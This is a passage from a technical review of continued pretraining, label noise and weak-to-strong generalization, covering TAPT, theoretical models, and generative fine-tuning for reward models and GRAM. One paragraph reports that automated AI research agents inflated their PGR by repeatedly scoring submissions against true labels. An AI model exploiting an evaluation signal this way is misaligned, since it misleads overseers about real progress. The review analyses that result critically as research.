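| Eight single-sentence tasks | 72.5 | 73.1 | 78.1 |
| Eight sentence-pair tasks | 69.8 | 59.6 | 76.8 |

The new method raised scores on all 16 tasks, while TAPT lowered them on 10, including every sentence-pair task. (The paper's text gives 12, but its table shows 10.) The score drops that *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* reports for TAPT with templates come from the same experiments, so they aren't independent confirmation.

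TAPT's poor results on sentence pairs seem to conflict with the gains Li and colleagues found on QNLI, MNLI and QQP. They used BERT, ordinary classifiers and about 1,000 labels, whereas Shi and Lipani had 32 or 48 labels for these tasks. The template can't be the only reason, because TAPT also hurt Shi and Lipani's ordinary classifiers on most of the sentence-pair tasks.

Shi and Lipani tested which part of the method matters by leaving out either the template or the pseudo-labels on the eight single-sentence tasks, using templates that the model learns during training. Both versions lost most of the average gain, but much of that loss came from one test of grammatical acceptability. Without this test, the average is 81.8 for fine-tuning alone, 82.4 with the template only, 84.1 with the pseudo-labels only and 85.5 with both. The pseudo-labels therefore account for more of the gain than the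 template does.

The accuracy of the pseudo-labels matters too. Random labels gave better results than fine-tuning alone in only 19 of 32 cases, and deliberately wrong ones usually made the results worse. The trained model's predictions were consistently better than random labels.

Prompt-based continued pretraining also did better than four self-training methods on four of five datasets. It averaged 72.8 over all five, compared with 70.4 for AdaMatch, the best of the four methods. On IMDb with 20 labels, FixMatch scored higher, at 95.3 to 93.5. The self-training methods were more reliable in this study than in Shi and colleagues' experiments. On AG News with 40 labels, fine-tuning alone scored about 85 in both studies, but FixMatch scored 85.4 in this one and 75.6 in theirs. This study used templates and a larger model, either or both of which may have made the early guesses safer to learn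 from.

Prompt-based continued pretraining had a smaller advantage over TAPT when Shi and Lipani used RoBERTa-base and much more unlabeled text. With 100 labels on IMDb and 200 on the other datasets, it beat TAPT by 4.1 points on Yahoo and 2.5 on IMDb, but by only 1.1 on Yelp, 0.4 on AG News and 0.2 on Amazon. It may therefore improve little on ordinary TAPT for single texts when unlabeled text is plentiful. The case for using it is strongest with templates and sentence pairs, where TAPT hurt performance. Shi and Lipani didn't test next-token models or any model larger than RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters).

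## What a better starting point does when labels are wrong

Wrong labels can come from pseudo-labeling, hurried raters, keyword rules or weaker models. Continued pretraining changes the model that learns from these labels but doesn't correct the labels themselves. How much this helps depends on whether the errors are random or systematic.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Random errors cancel when a model learns the most common label for reviews it can't tell apart. If 30 percent of labels are wrong at random, the majority of five labels is wrong 16 percent of the time, and the majority of 25 is wrong 2 percent of the time.

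The model's representations determine which reviews' labels it can combine. If sentiment stands out in them, the model can combine labels from reviews of very different films. If genre and writing style stand out more, it has to learn to recognize sentiment separately for each combination of the two, with fewer labels for each. A better starting point therefore helps against random label errors for the same reason it helps when labels are scarce.

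When label errors are systematic, the result depends on whether the model also represents the feature that causes them. Suppose that of 1,000 reviews, 500 are positive, 400 are plainly negative and 100 are negative but sarcastic. A rater who mistakes the sarcastic reviews for positive ones and labels the rest correctly is 90 percent accurate. If the model's features separate praise from blame but not sarcasm from plain speech, it has to treat all 500 negative reviews alike. Since 80 percent of them are labeled negative, it learns to call them all negative and is more accurate than the rater. If its features also distinguish sarcasm, it can fit every label by learning to call sarcastic reviews positive, which lowers its accuracy to 90 percent.

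The gradient that the model gets from $n$ labels has three parts:

$$\hat g = g + b + \varepsilon_n,$$

where $g$ is the average gradient from correct labels (weakened by any random errors), $b$ is the bias from systematic errors and $\varepsilon_n$ is random variation. The typical size of $\varepsilon_n$ falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so a hundred times as many labels make it ten times smaller, while $b$ stays the same.

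Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, found a large difference between the two kinds of error. When they changed 60 percent of the labels in AG News to another topic at random, BERT's accuracy fell only from 94.4 to 89.5 percent. AG News has four topics, so among the articles on any one topic, the correct label was still the most common, at 40 percent compared with 20 percent for each of the others.

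The test of systematic errors used Hausa news headlines with labels from keyword rules, such as a list of countries and capitals for the topic "Africa". Half of these labels were wrong, and BERT reached 47.0 percent accuracy when trained on them, compared with 83.6 percent when trained on correct labels. The rules often labeled political stories "Nigeria", and stories that did belong under "Nigeria" got far more wrong labels than correct ones. The Hausa set had only 2,045 training headlines, compared with 108,000 articles in AG News, so random errors might also have done more damage there than in AG News.

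The training losses also support this. With 70 percent random label errors in AG News, the wrong label had the higher loss in more than 90 percent of pairs of one wrong and one correct label when Zhu and colleagues stopped training, so BERT was learning the correct labels first. The losses separated correct labels from wrong ones much less well when the labels were made by rules.

### Pretraining as finding a direction

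*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a biased supervisor in a simplified mathematical model. Each text is a list of $d$ random numbers, $x$, which has equal variance in every direction except $v$, where the variance is larger by $\lambda$. The true concept is a direction $v_*$, and the correct label is $f(v_*^\top x)$ for some nonlinear function $f$. The supervisor uses a wrong direction, $v_{\text{weak}}$, and so labels each text $f(v_{\text{weak}}^\top x)$. All these directions, and the student's direction $w$, have length 1, so training moves $w$ across the unit sphere.

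Pretraining is represented by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabeled data vary most. The student therefore starts close to $v$. Its alignment with the concept depends on

$$\rho = |v^\top v_*|,$$

which is 1 if the dominant direction is the concept itself and 0 if the two are unrelated. With $\rho=0.9$, the student starts about 26 degrees from the truth. A random starting point in 200 dimensions typically has an alignment of about 0.07, or 86 degrees. For the difficult concepts in this model, a student that starts at random makes almost no progress even with correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to $d$.

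The supervisor's errors change the average gradient by at most $\phi$, which is a limit on the size of $b$ above. Within some region around the truth, Yao and colleagues prove that

$$\langle \nabla L_{\text{weak}}(w),\, w-v_*\rangle \ \ge\ \mu\|w-v_*\|^2-\phi\|w-v_*\|.$$

Here $L_{\text{weak}}$ is the average loss on the supervisor's labels, and $\mu$ describes how sharply the loss on correct labels curves around the truth. Training moves $w$ against the gradient, so a small step brings it closer to $v_*$ whenever the left side is positive. If $r$ is the distance $\|w-v_*\|$, the right side equals $r(\mu r-\phi)$. The pull toward the truth is therefore guaranteed only when

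$$r>\frac{\phi}{\mu}.$$

Suppose $\mu=1$ and $\phi=0.05$. The limit $\phi/\mu$ is then 0.05, or about 2.9 degrees on the unit sphere. At a distance of 0.2, the right side is $0.2\times(0.2-0.05)=0.03$, so a small step brings the student closer to the truth. At a distance of 0.03, the right side is −0.0006, so the supervisor's bias may move the student farther from the truth. A better starting point doesn't change the limit, but halving the bias would halve it.

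The argument guarantees that the student is closer to the truth than its supervisor only if the student starts and stays inside the region while the supervisor is outside it. The supervisor's direction fits its own labels perfectly, so the gradient there is zero. If that direction lies inside the region, substituting it for $w$ in the inequality gives $0\ge r(\mu r-\phi)$, so the supervisor is also within $\phi/\mu$ of the truth. In this model, much of the benefit of pretraining is that the student can start closer to the truth than its supervisor.

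The simulations fit this reading. The supervisor was 60 degrees from the truth. Students that started 46 or 26 degrees away moved closer to the truth at first, but with more training they slowly drifted back toward the supervisor's level of error. A student that started 84 degrees away never beat the supervisor. In another test, a student overtook its supervisor at a suitable learning rate despite starting farther from the truth, so a closer start isn't always necessary.

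The size of the region is uncertain. For three example functions, the proof guarantees a radius of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees. Yao and colleagues say the region is much wider in their simulations, at about 50 degrees. But they started those simulations at 49.5 degrees, by setting $\rho$ to 0.65, so the 50-degree figure is roughly the angle they chose to test and is little evidence of where the region ends. The supervisor's bias was also larger than the pull toward the truth in all three simulations, for example 0.288 compared with 0.245.

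### Students from different points in pretraining

Yao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models. As students, they used checkpoints, copies of a model saved during its original training. Pythia-1B supervised 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, and OLMo-1B supervised 317 checkpoints of OLMo-7B. The tasks were to recognize the more helpful or the more harmless of two responses. Each student made one pass over 4,000 comparisons labeled by its supervisor, and the results are averages over five seeds.

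Roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat the supervisor. These cover only about 3 percent of Pythia's training, because its public checkpoints are closest together at the start. Later checkpoints passed the supervisor, then accuracy leveled off and fluctuated. OLMo followed a similar pattern, and so did both models on the second task.

Students also tended to be more accurate when a linear probe could detect the relevant concept in the same checkpoint. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for. The probe figures cover the first 50 checkpoints.

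| Student and task | Fit with probe accuracy | Fit with text-prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Probes were the better predictor in three of the four cases. But many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation is weak evidence that linear readability causes the student's success. The experimental setup may also produce part of the correlation. The main text describes each student as a linear layer on a frozen model, while the appendix describes fine-tuning. If the models were frozen, each student was itself a linear probe trained on the supervisor's labels, and we should expect its accuracy to follow that of other probes.

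Yao and colleagues call pretraining essential for a student model to surpass its supervisor, but they limit this claim to large language models. They also discuss theoretical work in which students that start from random weights surpass their supervisors through early stopping or greater capacity.

### Knowing roughly where the concept lies

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes a less precise starting point. Pretraining has found an $s$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional space that contains the concept's direction, but not the direction itself. The student produces inputs that lie almost entirely in this subspace, the weak supervisor scores them, and the student trains on a transformed version of the scores.

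The number of examples the student needs then grows as $s^{3/2}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on $d$. For instance, if $d$ is 4,096 and $s$ is 64, then $s^{3/2}$ is 512. A method that draws inputs equally from all directions needs a number that grows at least in proportion to $d$. (The theory leaves out constant factors, so 512 isn't a prediction of how many labels a real model would need.)

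In a simulation with $s=128$ and $d=1{,}024$, training on the weak supervisor's scores for 10,000 steps brought the neurons that met the theory's starting conditions to an alignment of about 0.95 with the new concept. Ordinary training with a correct teacher hadn't converged after 20 million steps, but it used inputs from all 1,024 dimensions, so much of the difference probably came from the choice of inputs. Ordinary training also turned neurons that served a related task toward the new concept, while training on the weak supervisor's scores left them nearly unchanged.

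This theory barely applies to a badly biased supervisor, because it requires the supervisor's error to be small, at most on the order of $1/\sqrt s$. That error also limits how accurately the student can learn the concept. When Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses its supervisor, they mean that it learns the task and keeps other abilities that the small supervisor never had. The student can do this without correcting any of the supervisor's mistakes.

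Awano and Suzuki use the theory to interpret generative fine-tuning, which is continued pretraining on the prompts and responses in preference data without using the labels that show which response was preferred. Burns and colleagues had found that this step improved weak-to-strong reward modeling. Awano and Suzuki suggest that it concentrates the student's inputs on the target task, which lets the student learn the concept more accurately. They add that it could also pull neurons for other tasks toward the same subspace and so increase forgetting.

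No proof or experiment supports this interpretation, which is offered as a remark. In the theoretical model, the student chooses its own inputs, whereas Burns and colleagues used a fixed set of comparisons. Generative fine-tuning could therefore have concentrated those inputs only by changing how the student represented the same texts. The theory also applies only to two-layer networks, a subspace that pretraining has already found, and concepts whose value stays the same when the input's sign is reversed. It covers how the first layer learns the concept's direction, but not how the second layer turns that direction into accurate scores.

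### From general pretraining to a short domain stage

Neither theory includes a second stage of pretraining. In Yao and colleagues' model, domain text could help by making the relevant direction vary more, which raises $\lambda$, or by bringing the dominant direction closer to the concept, which raises $\rho$. It could hurt if the dominant direction in the new text tracks film genre or, in preference data, whatever raters approve of.

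A short stage also has less text from which to find the direction. To reach an alignment of $\tau$, Yao and colleagues require

$$\lambda>\sqrt{\frac{1+\tau^2}{\alpha(1-\tau^2)}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of unlabeled texts divided by the number of dimensions. For $\tau=0.7$, $\lambda$ must exceed 1.7 if there is one text per dimension and 5.4 if there is a tenth as many. With a tenth of the text, the direction therefore has to stand out about three times as much.

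That calculation assumes training from scratch, but a real domain stage starts with a model that has already learned a great deal. The Pythia results suggest that a fully pretrained model is far past the point where students start to outperform their supervisors. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect another jump of that size from domain text, though a closer starting point could still help.

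In *Task-Adaptive Pre-Training for Boosting Learning With Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) repeated their earlier experiments with and without a short stage of TAPT before fine-tuning. In one version, they stopped training when accuracy peaked on a validation set whose labels had the same kind of errors as the training labels. In the other, they trained until the loss stopped falling. The table gives accuracy on correctly labeled test sets.

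| Dataset | Wrong labels | BERT, stopped early | With TAPT | BERT, trained to the end | With TAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | None | 94.4 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 94.7 |
| AG News | 40%, random | 92.4 | 92.9 | 84.5 | 82.6 |
| AG News | 60%, random | 89.5 | 91.0 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
| AG News | 70%, random | 85.5 | 87.6 | 43.8 | 36.6 |
| IMDb | None | 94.0 | 94.9 | 94.0 | 94.8 |
| IMDb | 20%, random | 92.1 | 93.5 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
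| IMDb | 40%, random | 85.9 | 90.8 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
| IMDb | 45%, random | 80.1 | 84.7 | 59.0 | 58.4 |
| Yorùbá headlines | 33%, from rules | 64.7 | 69.6 | 63.9 | 66.8 |
| Hausa headlines | 50%, from rules | 46.4 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 47.3 |

(The paper's summary table gives slightly different Hausa scores and a gain of 0.85 points with early stopping.)

With early stopping, TAPT helped more when more labels were randomly wrong. Its gain on AG News rose from about half a point with correct labels to 2.1 points with 70 percent wrong. On IMDb, the gain rose from 0.9 points to between 4 and 5. The largest IMDb gains are uncertain because the scores with 45 percent of labels wrong had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points over five runs.

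When training ran to the end, TAPT lowered accuracy on AG News by about 7 points with 60 or 70 percent of the labels wrong. At 70 percent, a model that repeated the label errors at the same rate on new articles would be right 30 percent of the time, and TAPT brought the score closer to that figure. TAPT may have made the wrong labels easier to memorize, perhaps because the model had already trained on the same texts. Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that TAPT helps consistently holds only with early stopping or a method designed to handle wrong labels, and even then one score fell by 0.1 points.

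TAPT can also improve the accuracy of such methods. In co-teaching, two networks each pick out the training examples that look correctly labeled and pass them to the other to train on. On IMDb with 45 percent of the labels wrong, co-teaching reached 83.8 percent accuracy on its own and 89.9 percent after TAPT.

When the labels had systematic errors, TAPT gained 4.9 points on Yorùbá headlines and little or nothing on Hausa ones. The most common label was correct for every Yorùbá topic, but not for the Hausa topic "Nigeria". This fits the idea that combining labels from similar texts helps only when most of those labels are right. But TAPT might also have helped with Yorùbá by teaching the model more of the language. Zhu and colleagues give no TAPT scores with correct labels for either language, so we can't separate the two explanations.

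These experiments never compare random and systematic errors at the same rate on the same texts. A direct test would take a real supervisor's labels, make a second set with the same number of random errors, and train on each with and without continued pretraining. It should also record how often the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes on new texts, since overall accuracy can rise while those mistakes remain.

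## Generative fine-tuning before weak supervision of a reward model

Burns and colleagues tried continued pretraining for a harder kind of wrong label, the predictions of a reward model much weaker than the student. Bootstrapping, which passes labels up through a series of increasingly large models, helped with chess puzzles but not with reward modeling. Generative fine-tuning, which first trains the student to predict the text of the responses that labelers compared, gave their best result on reward modeling.

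### The procedure

The data came from several datasets that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each dialog came with at least two candidate responses, which labelers compared in pairs. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Train a small model on the labelers' choices in half of the comparisons. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Use it to predict the preferred response in each of the other comparisons.
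3. Take a larger pretrained model and train it to predict the text of every dialog and response, ignoring the labelers' choices.
4. Replace its word-predicting output layer with one that gives each response a single score, and train it on the weak labels for one pass. This is the strong student.
5. Put another copy of the larger model through step 3, then train it on the labelers' choices. This is the strong ceiling.

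Step 3 uses the ordinary next-token loss. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the labeler prefers a response that says eight minutes to one that says 40. The loss has no term for that preference, so the student learns to predict both responses. Keeping the worst-ranked responses matters because training only on the preferred ones would have shown the student what labelers like.

Step 3 also gives the model far more to learn from than the labels do. Four 200-token responses provide 800 tokens to predict, but at most six pairwise comparisons.

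The weak labels in step 4 are soft, so the loss is lowest when the student matches the supervisor's probabilities. This loss doesn't discourage the student from copying the supervisor's mistakes, so any improvement has to come from what is easy for the student to learn.

All the models were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that had not been trained as chat assistants. They shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and the largest used about 10 million times as much compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues give the models' sizes in compute and don't report parameter counts. In their main illustration of the reward-modeling result, a "GPT-2-level" model supervised a "3.5-level" one. These names indicate rough levels, since the experiments didn't use GPT-2 or GPT-3.5.

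Developers usually train a reward model from a model they have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The plain baseline skipped this stage and started from a model with only general pretraining. Some of the gain from generative fine-tuning may therefore come from restoring this usual stage.

### The adjusted ceiling

Generative fine-tuning also improved the models trained on the labelers' choices, so the old ceiling was no longer a fair comparison. Suppose the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling 80 percent. Generative fine-tuning raises the student to 70 percent and the ceiling to 82. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

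$$\frac{70-60}{82-60}=\frac{10}{22}\approx 45\%.$$

Burns and colleagues used the adjusted ceiling. Keeping the old ceiling would give 10/20, or 50 percent, which would overstate the result because the student had the extra stage and the ceiling model did not.

The adjustment doesn't fully solve the problem, however, because PGR can rise even when generative fine-tuning helps the student and the ceiling equally. Let $s$ be the student's lead over the supervisor and $g$ the ceiling's lead. If the extra stage adds $a$ points to the student and $b$ to the ceiling, PGR rises whenever

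$$\frac{a}{b}>\frac{s}{g}.$$

When PGR starts at 10 percent, it rises if the student gains more than a tenth of what the ceiling gains. For example, accuracies of 60, 61 and 70 percent for the supervisor, student and ceiling give a PGR of 10 percent. If generative fine-tuning adds 2 points to both the student and the ceiling, PGR rises to 3/12, or 25 percent, although the student is still 9 points below the ceiling.

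Burns and colleagues also gave the supervisor the generative fine-tuning stage, and PGR still improved. This suggests that the gain isn't only an equal benefit to every model, since adding 2 points to all three models would leave PGR at 10 percent. However, larger models may gain more from the stage than small ones. The student in this version also learned from a different supervisor's labels, which may have been more accurate.

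### The size of the gain

| Training of the student | Approximate PGR on reward modeling |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on weak labels | 10%, and almost never above 20% |
| With early stopping on true labels | 5 points higher than plain fine-tuning |
| With generative fine-tuning | 10 to 20 points higher than plain fine-tuning |
| With both | 30 to 40% |

Burns and colleagues write that generative fine-tuning improved PGR by approximately 10 to 20 percent, which must mean percentage points. A relative improvement of 20 percent would raise a PGR of 10 percent only to 12 percent, and early stopping could not bring that close to 30 percent. They plot the accuracies behind these figures but don't state them in the text, so the published numbers are rough.

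Early stopping helps because the student starts to learn its supervisor's errors during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen all the data once. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy against the labelers' choices in the test set and kept the point in training where it was highest.

They call this "cheating" because it needs the true labels that the supervisor is supposed to replace. Picking the best of many noisy measurements also slightly overstates accuracy. The 30 to 40 percent figure is therefore an estimate of what generative fine-tuning might achieve with a very good stopping rule, and no one could obtain it from weak labels alone.

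Without true labels, training can be stopped when the student best matches held-out weak labels. On the language benchmarks, this rule raised PGR by about 5 points over training to the end, compared with about 15 points for stopping on true labels. Burns and colleagues did not use this rule in their reward-modeling runs.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, TAPT could lower accuracy when many labels were wrong and training ran to the end. The generative stage improved reward models even without early stopping, but these models made only one pass over the weak labels, so they had less opportunity to memorize them.

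### Whether salience explains the gain

Burns and colleagues chose generative fine-tuning because they expected it to make the task more salient to the student. The higher PGR is consistent with this, but they don't report probing the student before and after the stage. They also don't report whether the stage made the student less likely to repeat its supervisor's mistakes. They do report this for another method, the confidence loss, which strengthens the student's own confident predictions even when they conflict with the weak labels. On language benchmarks, this loss mainly reduced agreement with the supervisor where the supervisor was wrong.

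Without an unrelated-text control, the experiment also can't rule out that the student got used to the layout of dialogs or benefited from longer training. A control could pair each response with another user's question, which would keep the length, layout and vocabulary of the responses but remove the connection between question and answer. If the student gained as much from these mismatched pairs, it would be hard to argue that it had learned to recognize helpful answers.

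The responses could also have taught the student new abilities. Burns and colleagues note that some responses may come from humans or stronger models, so the text can carry useful information even without the preferences. Suppose labelers prefer the human response in 70 percent of comparisons between a human and a model. Humans and models write differently, so learning to predict their text could lead the student to represent who wrote each response. That feature alone would predict 70 percent of these choices correctly, and the student would only need the weak labels to learn which kind of writer labelers usually prefer.

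This matters because people supervising a model more capable than themselves would have no stronger author to write the responses it learns from. Burns and colleagues suggest collecting responses only from weaker models but leave this for later work.

They raise a similar concern about general pretraining, since their models had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks. They used image models to test whether weak supervision works without such exposure. The students were linear classifiers on top of DINO networks, which had been trained on images without labels. The supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, classified 56.6 percent of images correctly. The better student reached 64.2 percent and its ceiling was 74.9 percent, for a PGR of about 42 percent. A student can therefore beat its supervisor without prior exposure to human answers, but this result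 provides little evidence about how much the responses contributed to generative fine-tuning.

### Probes after training on weak labels

In a separate experiment on language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues used a different kind of training. They fine-tuned a model on weak labels, froze it, and trained a linear probe on its final activations using true labels.

| Training of the model | Linear probe on true labels | Average accuracy |
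|---|---|---|
| General pretraining only | Yes | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels | Yes | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on true labels | No | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 6 of the 10 points between the first probe and full fine-tuning. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of models fine-tuned on weak labels. Training on imperfect labels apparently made the correct concept easier to read out, even though the model's output layer had learned to follow the supervisor. Burns and colleagues connect this to earlier work in which models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers but still represented the right concept well.

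This result doesn't show that generative fine-tuning works in the same way. Weak labels are often wrong, but they still indicate which distinction the task depends on, and the text of the responses doesn't. The probe also needed true labels, so a weak supervisor could not achieve the 78 percent. Burns and colleagues propose building on the result by first fine-tuning on weak labels and then looking for the concept with simpler methods based on linear probes.

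The same kind of test would work for the reward model. A researcher could train probes to predict the labelers' choices before and after generative fine-tuning, using anywhere from 20 to several thousand labels, and do the same for the weak supervisor's choices. If the supervisor's choices became easier to predict by the same amount as the labelers', fine-tuning would have made the supervisor's errors more salient along with the correct preferences.

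### Replications and later uses

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) lists generative fine-tuning among its methods and reports that it raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percent, or to 30 to 40 percent with early stopping. Burns and colleagues had already published the same figures, as well as the same rise from about 25 percent to nearly 80 with the confidence loss, so the paper may not have repeated the experiment.

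The paper's description of its experiment doesn't support these reward-modeling results, because it lists 22 language tasks and a chess dataset but no preference data. The table of results with one method removed also conflicts with its caption, which names generative fine-tuning as one of the two most important methods. PGR was 0.70 without generative fine-tuning, 0.60 without the confidence loss, and 0.55 without bootstrapping. By the caption's rule that lower values mean greater importance, generative fine-tuning mattered least. The paper can't count as an independent replication.

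Other researchers have continued to study weak-to-strong reward modeling without this stage. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses small GPT-2 and Pythia models to test a theory. Yao and colleagues compared students from different points in general pretraining, so their results concern what a model learns before training on preference data.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied a setting close to one where generative fine-tuning would be a natural baseline. Their student had only general pretraining and had to learn chat preferences from a weaker model. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, none of which was generative fine-tuning, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 after five days. The five methods Wen and colleagues describe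 in detail mostly select, reweight or correct the weak labels, and none first trains the student to generate the responses.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score based on true labels. As with early stopping on true labels, this gave them information that a weak supervisor couldn't provide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4. (Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but the fuller account identifies one with a PGR of 0.78.)

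In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the student's advantage carries over to other preference data, which Burns and colleagues had not done. A student trained on one set of harmlessness comparisons beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on new examples from the same set, but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness set. Their explanation is that training on weak labels can pull the student's representations toward features of one dataset. Keeping the representations closer to those of the original model gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons.

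Generative fine-tuning on one dataset's responses could cause the same problem, because it also moves the student toward that dataset. It could instead help by teaching the student about responses in general. Testing the student only on comparisons from the same source can't show which effect occurs.

Le and colleagues also give an extreme example of how unstable PGR can be. One of their students had a PGR of 1,537.5 percent on its training dataset but transferred poorly to another dataset. A student 1.23 points above its supervisor would get this score if the ceiling were only 0.08 points above the supervisor.

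| Study | Weak supervisor and strong student | Preference data | Training on responses before weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Relatives of GPT-4 | ChatGPT comparisons | Yes |
| Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama | Relatives of GPT-4 | None listed | Described, with the 2023 figures |
| *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | GPT-2 and Pythia models | One harmlessness dataset | None described |
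| Yao and colleagues | Pythia 1B and 6.9B; OLMo 1B and 7B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | None described |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen1.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B | Two chat datasets | None described |
| Le and colleagues | Llama 1B and 8B; Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | Six helpfulness and harmlessness datasets | None described |

The Llama students in the last row were instruction-tuned, so they had already learned from many requests and responses. Generative fine-tuning might add less to such models than it did to the pretrained models of 2023.

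None of these later studies independently reproduces the 2023 procedure, so the evidence for it still comes from one team working with private data and models. A replication with public models would be fairly quick, since each fine-tuning run in Wen and colleagues' setup took less than two hours. *GRAM* (2025) also uses unlabeled responses to prepare a reward model, but with a different training procedure.

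## Reward models pretrained on unlabeled response pairs

GRAM, a 2025 reward model, provides the most direct public evidence on whether it helps to train a reward model on response text before training it on preference labels. Unlike the 2023 weak-to-strong experiment, GRAM uses public models and data, and its training on unlabeled data teaches it to write two responses to each prompt.

Most reward models score each response. GRAM, a generative reward model, keeps the language model's word-predicting output layer. Given a prompt and two responses, it predicts "A" or "B" to indicate the better one.

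### Two responses, then a choice

In the first stage, the model sees a prompt $x$ and learns to generate the responses $y_a$ and $y_b$ one after the other. The loss ignores which response raters preferred:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}=-\log\pi(y_a\mid x)-\log\pi(y_b\mid x,y_a).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the text. The first term trains the model to answer the prompt, and the second trains it to generate another answer given the first answer.

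*GRAM* argues that this pretraining gives the model general knowledge of how responses compare, but the loss alone doesn't guarantee that. The first response helps the model predict the second because the two share a topic and often a length. The model needs to represent which response is better only if doing so also helps it predict the words.

In the second stage, the model reads both responses in a single string $s$ and learns to name the preferred one. If raters preferred the first, the loss is

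$$\mathcal{L}=-(1-\epsilon)\log\pi(\text{A}\mid s)-\epsilon\log\pi(\text{B}\mid s).$$

Giving the wrong answer a small target probability $\epsilon$ is called label smoothing. If $z$ is the model's raw score for "A" minus its raw score for "B", the same loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(z)+\epsilon z.$$

The first part is the usual reward-model loss, and the second penalizes a large lead for the preferred response. Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as $z$ grows. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the value GRAM uses, the loss is lowest when the model gives "A" a 90 percent probability.

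Label smoothing with a target of 0.9 for the preferred response produces the same loss, on average, as randomly flipping 10 percent of correct labels. It therefore stops the model from becoming too confident, but it can't correct for a rater who consistently favors the wrong kind of response.

GRAM scores a single response by comparing it with a reference response in both orders and averaging its two probabilities of winning. A response that wins with probability 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second scores 0.7.

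### The gain from the unlabeled stage

GRAM started from instruction-tuned Llama models with 8 and 3 billion parameters. Training used 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection, with the labels hidden in the first stage. The description suggests that both stages used the same comparisons. If so, the first stage added no new text, and the gain came from also training on the same text without labels.

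The table gives accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback comparisons and on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 comparisons from other sources.

| Reward model | 8B, Unified-Feedback | 8B, RewardBench | 3B, Unified-Feedback | 3B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each response | 69.3 | 74.1 | 68.3 | 72.8 |
| Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 65.3 | 78.8 |
| Generative, some weights frozen | 65.4 | 82.6 | 63.7 | 76.8 |
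| Generative, label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 66.2 | 79.0 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 83.6 |

The closest comparison is with label smoothing alone, which GRAM beat on RewardBench by 4.4 points with the larger model and 4.6 with the smaller one. Sampling error on 3,000 test comparisons is less than a point, so the choice of test items is unlikely to explain these gains.

However, the baseline used a standard form of smoothing, while GRAM used its own. An appendix to *GRAM* compares the smaller model with and without the unlabeled stage, using the same smoothing for both. The stage adds 3.4 points with GRAM's smoothing (from 80.2 to 83.6), 3.5 with the standard form, and 3.3 with none. About 3.4 points is therefore a better estimate of the stage's effect on the smaller model than 4.6.

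In a separate test, removing the first stage lowered RewardBench accuracy by 3.9 points. Keeping the stage but training only on the first response of each pair lowered it by 1.9 points. That version is the closest to generative fine-tuning, so it seems that learning to write one response provides about half the benefit and the second response provides the rest.

The developers also removed the second stage, so the model never trained on preference labels. They describe its accuracy as comparable to the full model's. The starting models were already chat assistants, though, and could probably judge responses to some extent. Testing those assistants with the same prompt would show how much of this ability came from the unlabeled stage.

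GRAM also received more training than its baselines, which learned from the labels without first training on unlabeled response pairs. No baseline received the same number of extra updates on unrelated text, so some of GRAM's 3 to 4 point advantage could come from longer training.

### Amount and domain of the unlabeled text

GRAM's accuracy on RewardBench generally rose with more unlabeled pairs, with the largest gain between none and 200,000. Its reported accuracy of 91.6 percent also reflects additional labeled data, so that figure doesn't isolate the value of unlabeled text.

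To test the effect of domain, they used 100,000 unlabeled pairs of different kinds and then 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries.

| Unlabeled pairs | Accuracy on summarization |
|---|---|
| None (the "vanilla" model) | 56.5 |
| General, with summarization removed | 67.4 |
| General, with summarization included | 71.6 |
| Summarization only | 74.7 |

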